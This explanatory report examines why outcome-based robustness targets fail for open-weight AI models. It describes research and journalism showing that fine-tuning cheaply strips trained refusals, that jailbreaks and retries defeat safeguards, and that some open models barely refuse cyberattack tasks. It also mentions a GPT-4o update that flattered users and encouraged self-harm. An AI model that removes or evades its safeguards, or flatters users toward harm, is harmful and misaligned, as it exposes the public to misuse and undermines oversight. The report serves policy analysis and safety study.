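# Open-Weight AI Models and Outcome-Based Safeguard Requirements

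## What is an open-weight model, and what is an outcome-based safeguard requirement?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and change it. An outcome-based safeguard requirement specifies how well a model must withstand attempts to misuse it, for instance by capping the share of harmful requests that succeed, and lets the developer decide how to meet that standard.

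Such a rule is attractive because an outsider can check the result without relying on the developer's claims. But it suits open-weight models poorly, because a developer measures its safeguards before release, and after release the people who hold the weights decide which safeguards stay. How poorly it suits them depends on what a download contains, who publishes such models, how capable those models are, and exactly what the rule requires.

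### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn one text into another. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to improve its predictions. The model's knowledge and behavior are stored in the weights rather than written by hand, so anyone who has the weights file has the model.

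Open-weight models vary greatly in size. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion at a time. Even at one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. Other open-weight models run on a personal device, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). People without the hardware for large models can rent access to them. The leaderboard *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, lists more than fifteen firms that serve K3.1 Pro.

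The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests and receive answers through an app or an API (a connection for other software), and the developer can read the traffic, refuse a request, close an account or replace the model overnight. With an open-weight model, the developer loses these controls over any copy that someone downloads. The holder can run the model without being monitored, keep it after the developer has withdrawn it, study its inner workings and pass on copies, and nobody can recall it.

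Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand of its own discharge letters so that it writes in the house style. Some companies also offer fine-tuning of their closed models, but on their own servers and under their own conditions. Someone who has the weights needs no one's permission, and can use the same technique to train the model to stop refusing requests.

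### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often write "open source" when they mean open weights. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledges in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that the phrase refers mainly to open weights when applied to AI models. Artificial Analysis uses the two terms as synonyms.

In ordinary software, "open source" has a stricter meaning: the source code is public, and anyone may use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains this definition, also asks AI developers for information about their training data, and hardly any leading model meets that standard. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for openness, examined sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came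 with the data recipe. One exception is a Swiss public consortium, which published weights, data and training code together.

Licence terms can also keep an open-weight model from being open source. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes the licence for Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement, and every user must accept an acceptable-use policy. That policy alone disqualifies the model as open source in the strict sense. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

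For misuse, whether people can download the weights matters much more than the licence. Someone who intends to break the law with a model will not be deterred by a contract term, and the weights are equally easy to alter under any licence. The term "open-weight" therefore refers only to whether the weights can be downloaded, and it covers both Meta's model and the Swiss one. The EU's AI Act has a narrower category, "free and open-source", with its own conditions on the licence and on what the developer must publish.

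### Why openness has defenders

Supporters claim several benefits for open weights, and the evidence for some of them is good. One is lower cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares the cost of a long simulated cyberattack at list prices. It was about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A firm that hosts a model itself also sends no data to the model's developer, and the developer cannot alter or discontinue the firm's copy. Independent researchers can do safety work that is impossible without the weights, as is part of AISI's own. Open weights also increase competition, though companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in it. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia,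 Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reports that those three companies and 22 other signatories defended open weights in a public letter in July 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and the three companies that did not sign keep their best models closed. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes how Moonshot ran out of computing capacity three days after launching Kimi K3 and stopped taking subscribers. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines and meet some of that demand. However, in Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a shortage of tools.

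### The field at the end of 2026

Most of the leading publishers of open weights are Chinese. The scores below come from an Artificial Analysis index that combines various tests into one estimate of general ability.

| Developer | Model | Total weights | Score (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 341 |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 774 billion | 327 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 324 |
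| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 323 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 321 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 320 |

Moonshot has a clear lead, and the rest are bunched together. Alibaba's entry stands out because it comes within a few points of models three to five times its size.

Meta is furthest along among American companies. Lambert places Meta's Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3. He estimates that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would outrank the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection. OpenAI and Google also publish weights, but not for their flagship models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 as open-weight in its table of model capabilities. It scores gpt-oss-120b, released in August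 2025, nine points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later without publishing its weights.

By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many different models, so the count covers only its own traffic and leaves out everyone who uses OpenAI or Anthropic directly.

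Open-weight models are about four months behind closed models in general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, or eight points on its index, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model can complete. The gap does not shrink steadily, as an October 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months.

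The lag in cyber skills bears more directly on safeguards, because it is the time defenders have to prepare before an ability found only in closed models appears in one that anyone can download. AISI measured the lag in July 2026 with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, attempted five times each, that ranged from work for a technically minded novice to work for an expert with ten years' experience. The second was a group of simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. The main network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, and got as far on the main network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six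 to ten through most of 2025.

AISI trusts its results on short tasks more, because it had only a few networks to test on, and it says its set-up probably understates the open models' abilities slightly. It also warned that the figure could not predict whether open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Some evidence came within two months. GLM-5.3 was released on 18 August, and in September Anthropic researchers reported that it could build working attacks on software from end to end without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's cyber index suggests less progress. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. If we count back from its release, that means January or February,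 before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true, because a model may acquire a particular skill and still score lower on average. Either way, defenders have a head start of well under a year.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, and it can sit in two places.

Late in training, the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it many of them, paired with answers that decline. Refusal is stored in the weights, like everything else the model has learned, so it comes with the download. Anyone who has the file can also change this behavior, often with little effort.

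Some safeguards operate outside the model, as separate software or as work done by staff. An input filter checks each request and blocks suspicious ones before they reach the model. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Monitoring can detect suspicious patterns across many requests that would seem innocent individually, and staff can then ban the account. The developer can apply these measures only to requests that pass through its servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies that other people run. A company that hosts an open model for paying customers can build its own filters, and many users would want it to, but someone seeking harmful answers from their own copy has no reason to install them.

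Some developers try to make up for the loss of external safeguards before release. Meta gave the downloadable version of Muse Spark extra safety training because the model would have to resist misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", and Meta advises anyone who deploys it to add guardrails. Lambert guesses that the extra training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by about one point, which would be a small drop. But the training puts the protection in the weights, where anyone who has them can alter it.

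### Rules about outcomes and rules about process

An outcome-based requirement sets the result to be achieved and leaves the method to the developer. Limits on car exhaust emissions work this way. A process-based requirement sets the steps the developer must take, such as testing, documenting, reporting and deciding, without fixing the result. An outcome-based requirement for safeguard performance amounts to a robustness target, usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when someone tries to get round its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a September report from Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes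 with Zhipu, GLM's developer, and chose the comparison, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to the choice of test.

A hypothetical outcome-based rule against helping people break into computer networks might require a model to answer no more than 1% of 2,000 harmful requests, even when testers can use any published trick to get answers. To check this, an inspector needs access to the model, the list of requests and a standard for what counts as a harmful answer. A model that answers 14 of the 2,000 has a rate of 0.7% and passes. The inspector doesn't need to know whether refusals or a filter produced the result.

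Even this simple rule has to state how sure the inspector must be, because with 14 successes in 2,000, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.4% to 1.2%. It also has to state how many attempts the testers may make. If a trick works once in a hundred attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Retrying takes little effort. AISI's testers got round DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

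An invented process-based rule for the same hazard might require the developer, before release, to test whether the model helps people break into networks, write up the methods and results, and have a named executive decide, with written reasons, whether to go ahead. An inspector would check the developer's file to see whether these steps were dated before the release, whether the testers worked on the version the public received and had enough skill and time to find anything, and whether the executive saw the results and dealt with them in the written reasons. A developer whose tests showed an attack success rate of 40% could comply if it recorded the figure and its reasons for releasing anyway, while one with a rate of 0.1% and no records would be in breach. A lawmaker can also combine process-based and outcome-based rules by requiring the developer to set its own limit in advance, in which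 case the inspector compares the test results in the file with that limit.

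## How easily are safeguards removed from published weights?

Safeguards are very easy to remove from published weights if the model has had only ordinary safety training. In 2024 researchers removed the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. In 2026 a newspaper did the same to a newer model in under ten minutes. The altered models keep nearly all of their general ability. There is much less evidence about what people do with them.

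Someone running their own copy of a model can leave out the filters around it. In their survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such tools trivial to disable, and for that reason don't count them among the safeguards specific to open-weight models. The remaining safeguard is the refusals the developer trained into the weights.

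### Why trained refusal is shallow

A language model picks up most of its knowledge early in training, when the developer trains it on trillions of words. Refusal training comes late and uses far less material, between thousands and millions of examples. It doesn't delete what the model has learned about chemistry or computer networks, and the developer wouldn't want it to, because pharmacists and network administrators ask about the same subjects. The finished model still has the knowledge but has been trained to refuse some requests for it.

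Fine-tuning can undo a model's habit of refusing requests. It adjusts the weights to make the answers in a set of examples more probable. If those examples show the model answering requests it used to decline, it becomes more likely to answer in general. The person doing this doesn't need to know any chemistry or teach the model any, so it takes much less work than training a model from scratch.

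### The first experiments, 2023–2024

In the widely cited paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned both the smallest chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI would fine-tune for customers on its own servers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows how many got the worst score.

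| Examples used for fine-tuning | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with answers | 0.3% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 harmful requests with answers | 0.3% | 80.0% | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| 10 harmless conversations that reward obedience (highest result) | 0% | 72.1% | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
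| Dolly, another such set | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. None of the 330 test requests appeared in the harmful training examples, and a hundred examples could hardly have taught a model the contents of 11 different fields, so the models must have known most of the answers already. The result in the obedience row supports this, since nothing in those ten conversations was harmful. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

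The last two rows matter to people who mean no harm. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters may end up with one that refuses less than the model it downloaded, and nobody there would notice unless they tested for it. Later work has found the same thing with other harmless material. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on grade-school math problems weakened its safety training.

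GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than Llama 2 here, so keeping the weights private doesn't protect the safeguards if the company fine-tunes the model on whatever a customer uploads. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of good refusals into the 100 harmful ones, the share of worst-score answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. OpenAI could impose a mixture like that on every customer, but Meta cannot impose it on someone who has already downloaded Llama. A well-meaning hospital could still choose to add the refusals itself.

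Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2, then the most capable open-weight model, to remove its refusals. They spent less than $200 on renting one graphics processor and generating the training examples. They then asked 783 questions in seven categories of misuse. Meta's original refused 744 of them, or 95%, and the altered model refused 5, or 0.6%. The altered model also refused only about a dozen of 103 further requests that involved copyright, a subject its training examples had left out. It scored about one percentage point higher than the original on each of two standard tests of general ability, so removing the refusals did not measurably reduce that ability.

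Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple wording trick on the unaltered models, which still refused between 35% and 55% of requests. Under the same trick, the altered 7-billion and 70-billion-weight models refused none. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards once instead of having to keep looking for tricks that work, as someone with only chat access must.

The price then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard methods on a single rented processor could remove the safeguards from Meta's next generation of models in five minutes for under $0.50 (the 8-billion-weight model) and in 45 minutes for under $2.50 (the 70-billion-weight model). Newer methods cut those times to one minute and 30 minutes. The smaller model's safeguards could also be removed for free in half an hour on a public cloud service. The paper also reports that removal took hundreds of processor-hours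 in 2022 and tens in 2023. Only one person has to do it, because the result fits in a file of under 100 megabytes that others can add to their own copies of the model.

### Ten minutes and no special equipment

By 2026, removing safeguards no longer required researchers. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, May 2026) reported on a Financial Times investigation with the AI safety group Alice. Using free software and no specialist hardware, the FT removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. The altered model answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

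The FT's report is good evidence of how little skill it now takes to remove safeguards. It is only a demonstration, though, with no success rate over a fixed list of requests and no comparison of the answers with what a search engine would have found. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the paper that stripping out safety features once took a more informed and persistent person but was now "much easier for the average person". The companies hardly disputed this. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to its safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, though a person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do and holds back any it considers catastrophic unless it finds sufficient mitigations. That defense relies on Meta's judgment of the model's abilities and includes no commitment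 that the refusals will last.

The most systematic measurements come from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Most were forms of fine-tuning, including two that used harmless data. For each model and method, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most damaging one. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An altered model counted only if it kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

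All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst method. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defenses, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the models were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had tried to harden, and they mostly did no better. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less. The ordinary 8-billion-weight Llama 3 averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

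The limit on lost ability mattered. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and sought the highest harmfulness score they could get, one Qwen model would answer anything, but its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A careless attempt to remove safeguards can therefore severely reduce a model's ability, and a refusal count alone would record that as a success. Studies that report only refusals deserve some caution for this reason, although Lermen and colleagues did check general ability and found it intact.

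The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models, all open to tampering "despite their built-in safeguards". That phrase slightly overstates the safeguards. Some of the 21 are base models, which developers publish before training them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The Mistral model that had received this training scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

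A bigger reservation is that the 21 models are small. None has more than 8 billion weights, while GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller check on two larger models and found no sign that size makes safeguards harder to remove. With the same kind of fine-tuning, a 32-billion-weight Qwen reached 0.86, against 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and a 70-billion-weight Llama reached 0.93, against 0.83. But this check covered only two models, both far smaller than the leading ones.

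At least one company has removed many of the usual safeguards from one of the largest open models for a commercial product. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto start-up that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". It launched its altered version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August, 13 days after Zhipu released the original. There are no independent measurements of how much the company removed or what else the model lost. Still, this small firm evidently regards such changes as ordinary product development, and its customers don't have to do the work themselves.

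### Models that barely refuse to begin with

Some leading open models have safeguards so weak that attackers would hardly need to remove them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an independent test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's own safeguards did not stop K3 from trying to write attack software or from attacking a simulated company network. The two institutes published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3 and before it was due to release the weights, so nobody outside the company could yet have altered the safeguards.

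K3 was weaker than the best American models but still dangerous. On the 32-step network attack described in the previous section, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. It did less well at writing attack software. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing. The best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

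The testers switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An ordinary customer would therefore get less out of them than the testers did, whereas K3's scores are close to what anybody could get. The simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had planted a route through it. They concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

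K3 wasn't unusual. AISI reported that safeguards largely did not hinder its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek refused occasionally, mainly on reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a finished program functions. Anthropic's researchers got similar results from GLM-5.3 with simple techniques. At least in this field, an attacker using a leading Chinese open model may meet too few refusals for removing them to be worthwhile.

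Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the offensive cyber skills of K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This differs from training a capable model to refuse, though someone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

### Altered copies and documented misuse

Casper and colleagues count "thousands" of downloadable text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer of the software that the FT used told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 such models with it since its release in 2025, and had downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He reported these figures himself and has an incentive to overstate them.

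Even if the figures are right, downloads don't reliably show how many people use a model, because one person or automated system can download the same file many times. OpenAI's official gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. At that rate, it collects as many downloads in four or five months as all the altered models from this tool had collected in total. However, people also make altered copies by other means, and nobody has a full count.

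Many people have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall describes how Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model in the summer of 2026. The commercial American models it tried first refused to analyze some of the malicious code, and it then used a Chinese open-weight model. Security researchers who study attacks face the same refusals, and a count of altered models doesn't distinguish these users from criminals.

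Misuse is most clearly documented for image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, citing sources that include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material. In these cases, the model's output is itself the harm. For text models, they cite research that found versions fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. This research shows that people built the models with bad intentions, but it provides little evidence of how much damage followed.

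Before a text answer leads to an injury, someone has to believe it, obtain materials or access, and carry out the plan without being caught. The answer also has to be right, which the usual tests barely check. The grader that Hossain and colleagues used rewards answers for being specific and convincing, and a recipe that doesn't work can be both. These tests also don't measure marginal risk, which is the help a release adds to what people could already get from search engines, textbooks and other models. A model that answers 95% of harmful requests has lost its safeguards, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether anyone is in more danger.

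In 2023 Lermen and colleagues thought current models posed limited danger, but they expected later ones to be much more capable. That has begun to happen for cyberattacks. Llama 2 was the best open model they could find to alter, and at least one of its successors can sometimes take over a simulated company network from start to finish. A model's answers can lead to real harm more directly in cyberattacks than in chemistry or biology, because a model with access to a computer can carry out many of the steps itself.

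## Why does a robustness target stop working once the weights are public?

A robustness target caps the worst result that attackers can get out of a model, so its meaning depends on what attackers can do. If a company hosts the model on its own servers, attackers can only send requests, which the company can monitor. Once the weights are public, attackers can change the model itself, and the worst result rises to about what the model would do with no safeguards. The pre-release test result still holds for the original model, but it no longer shows how much harmful help people can get.

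### The worst case over a class of attackers

Suppose a rule caps the attack success rate at 1%. The cap has to hold against the best method anyone can find, because attackers share methods and a good trick spreads quickly. Write A for the set of methods available to attackers, and r(a) for the share of harmful requests that succeed with method a. The rule then requires:

max r(a) ≤ 1%, over every a in A

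Testers can't try every method in A, so they try some and record the highest rate they reach. That rate is a lower bound on the true worst case. With a hosted model, the provider can keep the two close together, because every method in A has to reach its servers as a request, and updating filters or closing accounts removes methods from A or makes them work less often.

Publishing the weights adds methods to A and removes none. Attackers keep all the prompt tricks and gain fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights, which, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes, require access to the weights. Adding methods can never lower the maximum, and these raise it greatly, because fine-tuning alone gets models with ordinary safety training to answer nearly every request.

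Good results on prompts can establish little about an open-weight model's safeguards, as a US government test shows. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, left the trained refusals in place and sent the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests. It then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a rule that counted only requests like these might have let the model through. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks in building attack software that weren't worded in an openly malicious way. CAISI called its safeguard results a lower bound because anyone running the model can remove the refusals. It tested no altered versions, so it did not measure how far the worst case lies above that bound.

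A lawmaker might respond by requiring models to withstand tampering too. Current open-weight models would then fail. All 21 that Hossain and colleagues tampered with gave harmful answers freely, so the rule would in practice ban publishing weights. It would also ban harmless models, because a simple count of answers would put a small model in breach even if everything it said about nerve agents was wrong. If the lawmaker leaves tampering out, a developer can pass by adding refusals that the first determined user will remove. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests already gives developers a reason to game evaluations "with superficial safeguards".

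### What the provider gives up on release

After release, people may not be using the model that the inspector tested. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, but *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared since it came out. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), an NPR report, gives a wider count of over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered with one particular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. No inspector tested those versions against any target, and the original model's score doesn't apply to them.

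Only a few people need the skill to make an altered version of the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) sorts potential misusers into four levels, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools up to groups with money and computing power comparable to a developer's. A hosted provider can try to keep the upper levels out. Publishing the weights gives all four levels access, and the upper levels can then supply altered copies to the lower ones. This assessment is somewhat more credible because it runs against the interest of some of its writers, who work for Zhipu, GLM's developer. They wrote the framework with the safety organization Concordia AI.

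The provider also loses the ability to fix the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. A developer can stop offering downloads to slow the spread, and can publish a safer successor in the hope that people switch. Tse and colleagues add that a fix works only where the people running the model install it, which people who want harmful answers won't do.

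A robustness target would stop working for public weights even if nobody altered them, because people keep inventing prompt tricks. A model that passes inspection in December by answering only 1% of harmful requests might answer 20% by March because of a trick nobody knew at the time of the test. A hosted provider can train against the trick or filter it out to bring the rate back under the cap, so the target can work as a continuing duty. A developer can't update weights that people have already downloaded, so it can meet the target only on the day of the test.

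Finally, nobody usually knows who removed the safeguards. A hosted provider has a user's account, a log of requests, and perhaps a payment record. Someone who alters downloaded weights does it on a private or rented computer, where the developer can't see it. Researchers can tell from the weights alone which original a copy descends from, but this identifies the developer, who already complied with the rule, not the person who made the change. Some people who alter models do identify themselves, like the Palo Alto start-up that advertises its altered GLM-5.3, but knowing who made a copy doesn't reveal who is using it. A regulator who found that the real rate had reached 90% would have nobody to order to reduce it.

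### The certified rate and the real rate

An illustrative calculation shows how far the two figures can differ. Suppose 500 people each send a model 200 harmful requests, for 100,000 in all. The developer has met a 1% target, so the original model answers 1,000 of them. Someone then publishes an altered copy that answers 99%, about the rate Lermen and colleagues achieved with Llama 2 in 2023. The table gives the number of harmful answers for different numbers of people using the altered copy. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer who has met a 0.1% target.

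| Misusers with the altered copy | Harmful answers, 1% target | Harmful answers, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5 of 500 | 1,980 | 1,089 |
| 50 of 500 | 10,800 | 9,990 |
| 250 of 500 | 50,000 | 49,550 |
| All 500 | 99,000 | 99,000 |

If five of the 500 people have the altered copy, the number of harmful answers almost doubles. If all 500 have it, the model they use answers 99% of harmful requests, while the certified figure is still 1%. The developer may have spent a great deal to reach the stricter 0.1% target, which makes the model ten times safer on paper. Compared with the 1% target, it prevents nine in ten harmful answers while nobody has an altered copy, but only about one in thirteen once 50 people do.

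A hosted provider would probably suspend an account long before its 200th harmful request, so 1,000 answers is too many for a well-run closed model. Accounting for this would widen the gap between hosted and published models. The calculation also ignores that some misusers would give up instead of looking for an altered copy, which would narrow the gap. The table counts useless answers alongside useful ones.

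### Closed models fail too

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the claim that safety controls on open models are pointless. He argues that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, either by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training a second model on the first model's answers. In his view, the chance that someone will remove a safety feature is a poor reason not to install it.

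He gives no measurements, but other work supports his point. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo as compliant as Llama 2, and Tse and colleagues accept that such services can override a hosted model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, still work even on heavily protected closed models. Some are simple, such as the requests written as poems that NPR mentions. So a 1% certificate for a hosted model can also be wrong, and if the provider sells fine-tuning, an inspector who ignores that service has tested too few methods.

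On the day of a test, then, open and closed models may differ only in degree. Fasano and colleagues found a very large difference between GLM-5.3 and Claude, but that reflects how well two companies protected their models, and another open model might do better. The difference that matters for a rule is what can be done after the test. A jailbreak of a closed model runs on the provider's servers, appears in its logs and uses an account that the provider can close. A customer's fine-tuned version of a closed model stays on those servers too. The provider can refuse the training data, mix in examples of good refusals or delete the version, and the customer has no file to pass on to 500 other people. When a hosted model misses its target, the provider can bring it back up to the target, and a regulator can require it to do so.

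This reply works less well for distillation. Someone who distills a closed model has their own weights and can publish a version that never refuses. But they have to collect many answers through a channel the provider controls, and a model that refuses harmful requests gives them little to copy in those fields. General skill in coding or chemistry would still carry over. To the extent that it does, a closed model's target fails in the same way as an open one's, and the provider cannot recall the copy either. MacCarthy's objection is right about this, but it weakens the case for targets on closed models without fixing the problem for open ones.

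Open releases can also make closed models easier to attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, because providers control and monitor what attackers can try on the closed models directly. A hosted model's robustness can therefore decline after another company's release, though its provider can respond.

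MacCarthy also disputes the claim that nobody can control published weights. To use a large model, he writes, people need a platform like Hugging Face to download it from or a cloud company to run it on, and US law can reach both. He is arguing for a ban on models that fail a safety review, but the same reasoning would apply to altered copies. His argument works best for the largest models. Tse and colleagues think misuse of these is limited to well-resourced groups for now, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The argument is much weaker for models that fit on a personal computer. Hugging Face and similar platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, according to Casper and colleagues. NPR reports that the developer of one popular tool for removing refusals is preparing to keep the tool available if platforms take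 altered models down. MacCarthy himself says the real difficulty is companies and servers outside US jurisdiction.

Takedowns move the group up a few rows in the table. To keep the real rate below twice the certified one, they would have to keep the altered copy away from about 99% of the people who want it. Takedowns may well be worth doing anyway, but that duty falls on platforms and cloud companies, and the developer's score on a refusal test doesn't make it easier to carry out.

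### Careless users and capped budgets

Most people never alter a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that anyone can switch off the filters developers publish alongside a model, but that these filters still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide methods is unlikely to look for a different version first. A refusal from the unaltered model may matter a lot to that person, and a test of the unaltered model correctly measures whether it refuses.

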